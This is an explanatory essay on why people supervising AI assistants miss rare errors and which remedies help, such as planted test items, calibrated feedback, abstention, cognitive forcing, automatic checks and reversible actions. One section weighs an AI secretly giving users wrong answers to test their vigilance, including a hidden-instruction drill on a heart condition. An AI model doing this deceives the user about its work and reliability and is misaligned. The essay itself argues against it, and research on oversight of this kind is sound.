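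Comparing people who choose the new assistant with people who keep the old one would repeat a problem from the seat belt studies, because careful people may choose differently from others. A better study would assign the assistants at random and follow both groups for months, including some people who had never used an assistant. Researchers could also tell only half of the people with the new assistant that it was more reliable. If that half checked less, the announcement would be the cause, since both halves had the same assistant.

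The records would have to include the number and kind of tasks as well as how well people checked. Otherwise, researchers could mistake the effects of extra work for lost vigilance, or miss the added harm when tasks have higher stakes. Researchers would also need to find out how people would have done any extra tasks without AI, and how often those people would have made mistakes.

Because serious errors are rare, such a study would have to be very large. Suppose the old assistant does serious harm in one session in 10,000, and the new one would halve that rate if there were no offset. Researchers would need about 1.25 million sessions with each assistant to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 50% offset from none. They would need more if a few users accounted for many of the sessions, or if much of the harm went unreported.

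AI companies have enough sessions for this, but their records are not ideal. In August 2026, Anthropic made an automatic check the default in Claude Code for several kinds of account, so a rise in sessions without manual approval since then doesn't show that users have chosen to delegate more. However, the new default affects cautious and careless users alike, so comparing harm before and after the change could help show how much harm manual approval had been preventing.

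Outside researchers could do some of this work. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* describes a pilot in which groups from Stanford, Oxford and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, designed their own studies of about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. Anthropic could review their work only for accuracy, privacy, confidential information and material that might help people break its rules. But conversations rarely show what happened afterwards. In its study of coding sessions, for example, Anthropic says it can't tell whether anyone later used the code. Estimating an offset would therefore also require records from the people and organisations affected by the results.

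## What helps users catch rare failures?

People miss failures for different reasons, and a remedy for one may not help with another. In the Volvo experiments, reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road, but more than a quarter of the drivers still hit the obstacle. An office manager who never opens the folder needs a reason to look. If she looks but sees what the agent led her to expect, she needs a way to form her own view first. If she can't tell an original scan from a copy, she needs practice or someone else's help.

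Telling people to stay alert is unlikely to be enough, because they may not notice when they have stopped. *Looks Fine to Me* reports a preliminary study of 12 people in which participants could describe supervising an AI less closely than they should have, but did not necessarily notice the lapse as it happened.

### False threats in real baggage

Many airports test their X-ray screeners with fake threats. A system called *threat image projection* adds a stored picture of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag, usually for 1% to 4% of bags. When a screener reports a threat, the system immediately shows whether it had added one. If it had, she inspects the bag again without the fake item. The airport gets a record of how many fake threats she catches, and she gets regular feedback in a job where real bombs almost never appear.

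Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, examined about 1.2 million projected threat images seen by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared each screener's record with the results of covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who caught more projected threats also caught more real items. A screener with an average record caught about 79% of the real items, and one whose record was a standard deviation better would have caught about 85%.

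Projection therefore reflects screeners' real ability to detect threats but overstates it, since they caught a larger share of the false threats than of the real items. One reason may be that some projected items look fake. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, found that about one image in six looked artificial, for example because a bomb lay at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. They estimated that without the badly aligned items, screeners at the airport they studied would have missed 12.8% of false threats instead of 11.7%.

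Neither study shows that projection makes screeners better at catching real threats, because neither had a comparison group working without it. In the study by Buser and colleagues, screeners caught a growing share of the false threats over four years, but they may simply have come to recognise the pictures. Buser and colleagues also warn that a screener who reports a threat and learns that it was not a projection may wrongly assume that the bag is safe.

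Laboratory experiments give better evidence about detection. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for missed rare targets, and only one worked. People searched a long series of bags, 2% of which contained a target, but were occasionally switched to short bursts in which half the bags contained one and they received feedback. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that they then missed rare targets at no higher a rate than common ones. They also raised more false alarms, so they had become more willing to report a target without getting better at recognising one.

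In later experiments, bursts also improved recognition by newly trained baggage screeners and by cytologists, who examine cells for signs of cancer. But the benefit fades within a few dozen images, and the bursts added 400 images to every 1,000. Airports add far fewer false threats than that. If 3% of bags contain a projected threat, threats are still rare, so projection may do more to motivate and measure screeners than to counter the prevalence effect.

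The type of planted error also matters. When people were searching for any tool, frequently showing them other tools helped them find a rare one. But putting a water bottle in 44% of images did not help people find a gun that appeared in 1%. By analogy, errors planted to prepare the office manager for a wrong deletion should be false requests to delete things, not misfiled letters.

### Feedback that makes the rare case familiar

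Caruso and colleagues found that ordinary feedback can make people miss more rare targets. A possible solution is to give feedback on a separate set of cases in which targets are common. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a field experiment with 290 users of DiagnosUs, an app where people compete for small prizes by labelling medical images.

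The users looked for cancerous white blood cells in images. They got no feedback on two thirds of the images, and 20% of these showed a cancerous cell. On the other third, they saw the correct answer after each response, and these responses determined who won the prizes. For some users, 20% of the images with feedback showed a cancerous cell, and for others 50% did. Some users answered yes or no, while others estimated the probability that the cell was cancerous.

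Users who saw the balanced feedback missed fewer cancerous cells in the images without feedback but raised more false alarms. Cancer was equally common in those images for everyone, so the mix of feedback images changed how readily people reported cancer.

Epping and colleagues also tried correcting people's probability estimates afterwards. They replaced each estimate *p* with a new one, *q*, using the formula

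ln(*q* / (1 − *q*)) = α ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) + β

The researchers chose α and β so that the corrected estimates fitted the feedback images, whose correct labels they knew. If α is 1 and β is 1.1, for example, an estimate of 35% becomes about 62%, so a cell that people thought was probably healthy now counts as cancerous. They made this correction for each person, and then again for the average of nine people's estimates. The table shows the results for users whose feedback images were 20% cancerous. Its last two columns are calculated for 1,000 images, 200 of them cancerous.

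| Who labelled the image | Cancerous cells missed | False alarms | Missed per 1,000 images | False alarms per 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 35–40% | 10–15% | 70–80 | 80–120 |
| One person, corrected | about 60% | about 3% | about 120 | about 24 |
| Nine people answering yes or no | 28% | under 3% | 56 | under 24 |
| Nine people, corrected one by one | about 55% | under 3% | about 110 | under 24 |
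| Nine people, average also corrected | about 9% | about 3% | about 18 | about 24 |

Correcting each person's ratings made the results worse, which Epping and colleagues attribute partly to each person having seen few feedback images. Correcting the group's average rating worked well because people shared a bias toward being too cautious about rating cells as cancerous. In one set of labels, about three quarters of the cells that the group had rated 29% to 43% likely to be cancerous were cancerous.

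A shared bias also limits how much extra reviewers help. Epping and colleagues re-examined an earlier experiment in which students missed 51% of cancerous cells on average when only 10% of cells were cancerous. Taking the majority view of seven students raised the miss rate further. If a company asks a second employee to approve an agent's request, that employee may make the same mistake as the first.

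The field experiment is a realistic test of these remedies, but cancerous cells made up a fifth of the images, far more than the share of errors in a good assistant's work. Every participant also got some feedback, so the experiment can't show how balanced feedback compares with none. The office manager also doesn't have nine people whose judgments could be averaged.

### Should an assistant ever err on purpose?

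Employers could plant errors in an AI's work in much the same way. Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, propose exercises in which someone adds a mistake to an AI's advice and checks whether the user rejects it. In their example, a hidden instruction makes a language model give a medical student a convincing wrong answer about a heart condition. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that employers could give a user who misses a planted error a break, a different task or retraining.

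The earlier example of a self-hiding loop shows the appeal of planting errors for users to catch. Its user came to miss nearly all of the assistant's ten errors a month. If someone planted 20 more each month and she counted them when estimating the assistant's error rate, she would keep catching 90% of all errors, missing only one real error and two planted ones a month.

On these figures, secret errors would reduce total harm even if they did as much damage as real ones, because she would miss three errors instead of nearly ten. If the system withdrew planted errors before anyone acted on them, the harm would fall further, to that of one missed error. The case for secrecy depends on whether the user discounts errors that she knows someone planted. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, participants knew that the researchers had added many extra targets, and they still found more of the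 real ones. Airport screeners also know that some of the threats they see are false.

A test that the user has agreed to differs from a secret error in two ways. She knows that some items will be false, but not which ones, and the system reveals each false item before it can do harm. For example, an agent could show the office manager a request to delete a folder of originals. The software would not delete the folder whatever she clicked, and the agent would immediately tell her that the request was a test.

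An assistant that secretly gave a user a wrong answer would deceive her about its own work, and she would suffer the consequences if she missed the error. It would also mislead her about its reliability. Bainbridge objected to making computers fail more often because operators who found out would stop trusting them, and that objection applies here.

Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026 to set out how its Claude models should behave, seems to rule out having Claude secretly insert errors to test users. It says Claude should basically never deceive the people it works with, and should not hand over deliberately weaker work while pretending otherwise. An employer could still use separate software to run a test that users have agreed to.

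Hunter and colleagues advise against running drills, even with prior agreement, in real work where a missed mistake could do serious harm before anyone stops it. In settings such as nuclear command, they say drills belong only in a training environment. After each drill, investigators should check that nobody acted on the false advice and explain the exercise to the user. The researchers also worry that staff may become anxious, reject good advice, or switch to AI tools that their employer doesn't monitor. They suggest experiments to find out whether the benefits of drills outweigh the drawbacks.

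A person's score on planted errors can also mislead. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* recommends counting false alarms as well as misses, because someone who rejected everything would catch every planted error. Small tests are also imprecise. If a reviewer catches half of 100 planted errors and wrongly rejects 5% of 100 correct outputs, her true catch rate at that false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%, by the paper's estimate of sampling error. A good score also shows only that she can catch the kinds of error that the testers thought to plant.

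### Saying where the doubt is

An assistant can also help by telling the user when it may be wrong, and the best time to do so is often before it answers. The 2025 editions of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave, ranked the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

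Leading models differ widely in how often they decline to answer rather than risk an error. Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests AI models, asks them difficult factual questions and measures how often they guess on those they can't answer correctly. In November 2026, it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of such questions at its highest effort setting. In late October, the figure for Google's Gemini 4 Argon was 4%.

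Suppose a user asks 1,000 questions, 400 of which the assistant can't answer correctly. An assistant that guesses on 59% of those 400 instead of declining gives her 236 wrong answers, and one that guesses on 4% gives her 16. She would have to catch 93% of the first assistant's errors to be left with as few as the second makes. An assistant that often declines may also refuse some questions it could have answered correctly, so the total number of right answers matters too.

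When an assistant says "I don't know," it also reminds a user who sees few errors that it has limits, and shows her where some of them are, without giving her a wrong answer to catch.

When the assistant does answer, the way it words its doubts affects whether people agree with it. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people medical questions and gave some of them answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the answers opened with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with the AI less and got more questions right, apparently because they accepted fewer of its wrong answers. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance.

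Users who follow AI advice less often do not always judge it better. In an experiment described in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025), 400 participants answered logic questions or estimated quantities from pictures, then saw a language model's advice and could change their answers. The experiment compared a disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain passages, and advice that left the final answer implicit. These three measures made people follow wrong advice less often, but generally did not make them better at telling good advice from bad. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists this experiment among several on how people handle AI errors.

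Highlighting may help more if it marks what users are likely to need to change. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) gave 30 programmers code written by an AI. Highlighting the parts that the model had rated least probable was no better than no highlighting. Highlighting the parts that a programmer would most likely need to change led to faster work and more targeted edits. A word can be improbable just because there were several good ways to write the code, so low probability is not always a useful guide to errors.

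Pointing users to the doubtful part of an output helps them more than giving them an explanation. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites evidence that people may take the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence without judging its content. Similarly, the physicians studied by Chanda and colleagues accepted wrong answers that came with plausible sources. If an agent wrote "I found no other copy of these scans", the office manager would have a specific claim to check, while a paragraph on how it identifies duplicates might only reassure her.

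Anthropic's constitution says Claude should be open about how confident it is. It also says people can rely on Claude in ways they would endorse on reflection, so someone who wants working code need not get a programming lesson. The rule on reliance that OpenAI added to its Model Spec in October 2025 concerns emotional dependence rather than unchecked work. Neither document gives users a way to tell which of an assistant's confident answers to check.

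### Why warnings on everything fail

Chatbots commonly display a general notice that they can make mistakes, which most people already know. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed a representative sample of 1,503 Americans and found high awareness of AI errors. Many respondents said they checked AI output, for instance against other websites, though people may check less than they say. Because the same notice appears on every answer, it also doesn't help users decide which ones to check.

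More selective warnings run into the problem that errors are rare. Suppose that ten of an assistant's 1,000 outputs are wrong.

| Warning appears on | Wrong outputs flagged | Correct outputs flagged | Share of warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every output | 10 | 990 | 1% |
| 90% of wrong and 20% of correct outputs | 9 | 198 | 4% |
| 90% of wrong and 1% of correct outputs | 9 | 10 | 47% |
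| 60% of wrong and 0.1% of correct outputs | 6 | 1 | 86% |

In ordinary use, 96% of the warnings from the system in the second row would be false alarms, and a user who learned to ignore them would be right nearly every time. The same system would look good in a test where half the outputs were wrong, because 82% of its warnings would then be right. The system in the last row avoids the false-alarm problem but gives no warning for four errors, and a user who assumed that outputs without warnings were correct would miss all four.

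Clinicians respond less to reminders when they get many of them. *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) studied the reminders a computer system showed to 112 primary care clinicians. With each additional reminder during a patient's visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept one. They also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats. The study was observational, and visits with many reminders may have involved sicker patients and busier clinicians, which could explain part of the drop.

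Making people more suspicious also leads to more false alarms. In the more realistic experiment in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the added targets almost tripled the false-alarm rate, to about 20%. A screening programme with that rate would recall about 200 healthy women out of every thousand. The researchers therefore advised against testing the method in a clinic, although it had helped people find more targets.

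Experts who check AI output raise false alarms too. *EduPanel* (2026) describes a system in which three AI agents rate videos of teaching. When researchers planted errors among its ratings, experts objected to 44% of the errors and 10% of the correct ratings. They did better with larger errors, catching 29% of ratings that were two points off and 55% of those four points off. At these overall rates, if only ten ratings in a thousand were wrong, the experts would make about four justified objections and 99 mistaken ones, which would soon tempt an employer to overrule them.

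### Making people think first

Another approach is to make users think before they accept the AI's answer. Researchers call this *cognitive forcing*. In the experiment that made the idea popular, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, asked 199 people to make meals healthier by replacing an ingredient. Some had to decide for themselves before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked.

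People in these groups followed wrong suggestions less often than people who saw a suggestion and an explanation immediately. But they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. The designs also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than those who don't, so the users who most need these designs may benefit least from them.

Later results are less encouraging. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (Ashktorab, Pan and colleagues, 2024), 34 people wrote answers based on documents with help from an AI that sometimes made things up. Forcing measures did not always reduce the damage. People often wrote a correct answer and then added the AI's answer to it, even when the two conflicted. Forming a view first was not enough for them because they did not treat the disagreement as a reason to investigate. Shi and colleagues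 also found that having people complete parts of a question themselves did not stop them from doing worse where the model was wrong.

Users who think harder also need something independent to check the AI's work against. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) planted errors in an AI's writing plans and carried each error over into the draft. Because the draft matched the plan, even a careful comparison of the two would not have revealed the error. To find it, a user had to go back to the task or the source text. To check the agent's summary of a folder, the office manager likewise has to open the folder rather than reread the summary.

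How much time a measure takes depends on how often it applies. An extra 30 seconds on each of the office manager's six hundred requests would add up to five hours. Applied only to the ten deletions in the earlier example, the measure would take five minutes, and she would be less likely to resent the interruption and look for a way to switch it off. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that users may dislike designs that reduce overreliance, which gives companies that compete for users a reason not to adopt them.

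### Practice for people who can no longer judge

None of these measures helps much if the user can't recognise an error. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* cites nuclear power, where American rules require operators to keep practising. A licensed reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every three months. An operator who works fewer must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning to normal duty. Operators also take a test every year.

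The paper suggests similar rules for people who check AI. They would do a minimum amount of checking without the AI and be tested regularly on cases with known answers. The paper cites a study of 126 airline pilots in which recent flying practice predicted performance on a manual landing approach better than total experience did. This is consistent with practice preserving skill, but pilots who fly by hand more often may have been better at it to begin with. The paper also notes that a designed exercise may not reproduce the range of cases people meet in routine work.

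When automatic checks suddenly fail, an organisation has no time to rebuild its staff's skill, but it can ask them to reject work more readily. In the paper's model, staff who had relied on a very good automatic checker would catch 50.6% of errors when it first failed if they rejected 20% of good work, compared with 21.5% if they rejected 5%. Rejecting that much good work might be acceptable for a few hours, but not as a permanent policy.

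### Arrangements that need less vigilance

Another approach is to rely less on the user's checking rather than try to improve it. In Anthropic's test, the automatic check caught 89% of the dangerous commands, while the human testers caught 13.6%. Boredom doesn't affect an automatic check, but the check can miss the same problems the agent misses, and users may come to trust it too much as well.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 AI systems in use, 74% of which depended primarily on human evaluation. It also describes two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. The difference in accuracy is too small to explain this gap, so the second system was probably better at picking out the work that needed review.

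Sending people only the doubtful cases saves them time and makes errors less rare among the cases they see. Suppose that ten of an agent's 1,000 actions are harmful, and a filter picks out 50 actions that include eight of the ten. Harmful actions then make up 16% of what the reviewer sees, instead of 1%. If she caught half of those eight, six harmful actions would get through, including the two the filter missed. If she instead had to review all 1,000 and did as well as Anthropic's testers did early in a session, about eight would get through.

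That calculation assumes that seeing fewer and riskier requests makes her more careful, which did not happen in Yan's experiment. A filter therefore needs to come with better information about each request and enough time to consider it. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend a reviewer who doesn't benefit from approving the work.

Making actions reversible reduces harm even if the user checks nothing. Suppose the office manager misses one wrong deletion in ten, and each one she misses takes ten hours to repair. Her software then starts moving deleted folders to a bin for 90 days, which cuts the repair time to ten minutes. Even if she feels so safe that she stops checking and misses every wrong deletion, she spends a sixth as much time on repairs as before.

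The manager still has to notice that the scans are missing before the bin empties. Some harm also remains after the files are restored. A doctor who treated a patient without seeing a missing scan can't take back that decision, and the manager can't recall a payment or a private letter by restoring a file. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* lists such outside consequences as a separate problem.

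Human approval is most useful for those few actions. If 0.8% of the actions in her office were irreversible, the share Anthropic estimated for its business customers and other developers, she would review about five of her six hundred requests. She could spend several minutes on each.

### Which remedies have the best evidence?

The table ranks the remedies by how directly experiments or field data show that they reduce missed failures or the resulting harm. The ranking is a judgement, since no study has compared all the remedies.

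| Remedy | Kind of miss it addresses | Evidence | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic checks | Approving without looking | Direct comparison with over 1,000 human testers | May block safe actions or share the agent's blind spots |
| Agreed planted errors, or feedback rich in errors | Demanding too much evidence before objecting | Several experiments, some with professionals, but none over months with an AI assistant | More false alarms |
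| Specific statements of doubt, or "I don't know" | Accepting a confident wrong answer | Randomised experiments with mixed results | Doubts may not match the real errors |
| Answering before seeing the AI's answer | Letting the AI's answer replace one's own view | Some success, but later results are mixed | Takes time, and users dislike it |
| Human review of only the few consequential actions | Not looking, because of fatigue | Mostly indirect | The filter may let a harmful action through |
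| Reversible actions | Any miss that someone discovers in time | Follows from the arithmetic, with little experimental testing | Some consequences remain |
| Regular practice without the AI | Being unable to recognise the error | Indirect, mostly from other professions | Costs time and may not match real failures |
| General warnings | None in particular | Little sign of benefit | People learn to ignore them |

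Reversible actions and automatic checks are worth adopting first because they work however little attention the user pays. Reversible actions are also often cheap, although they rank low because few researchers have tested them. After those two, the choice depends on why people are missing errors. Planting errors in the work and counting both misses and false alarms can help an employer find out. A reviewer who misses errors but almost never objects to good work may need feedback that includes more errors. One who also objects to much of the good work probably can't tell good work from bad, and needs practice instead.
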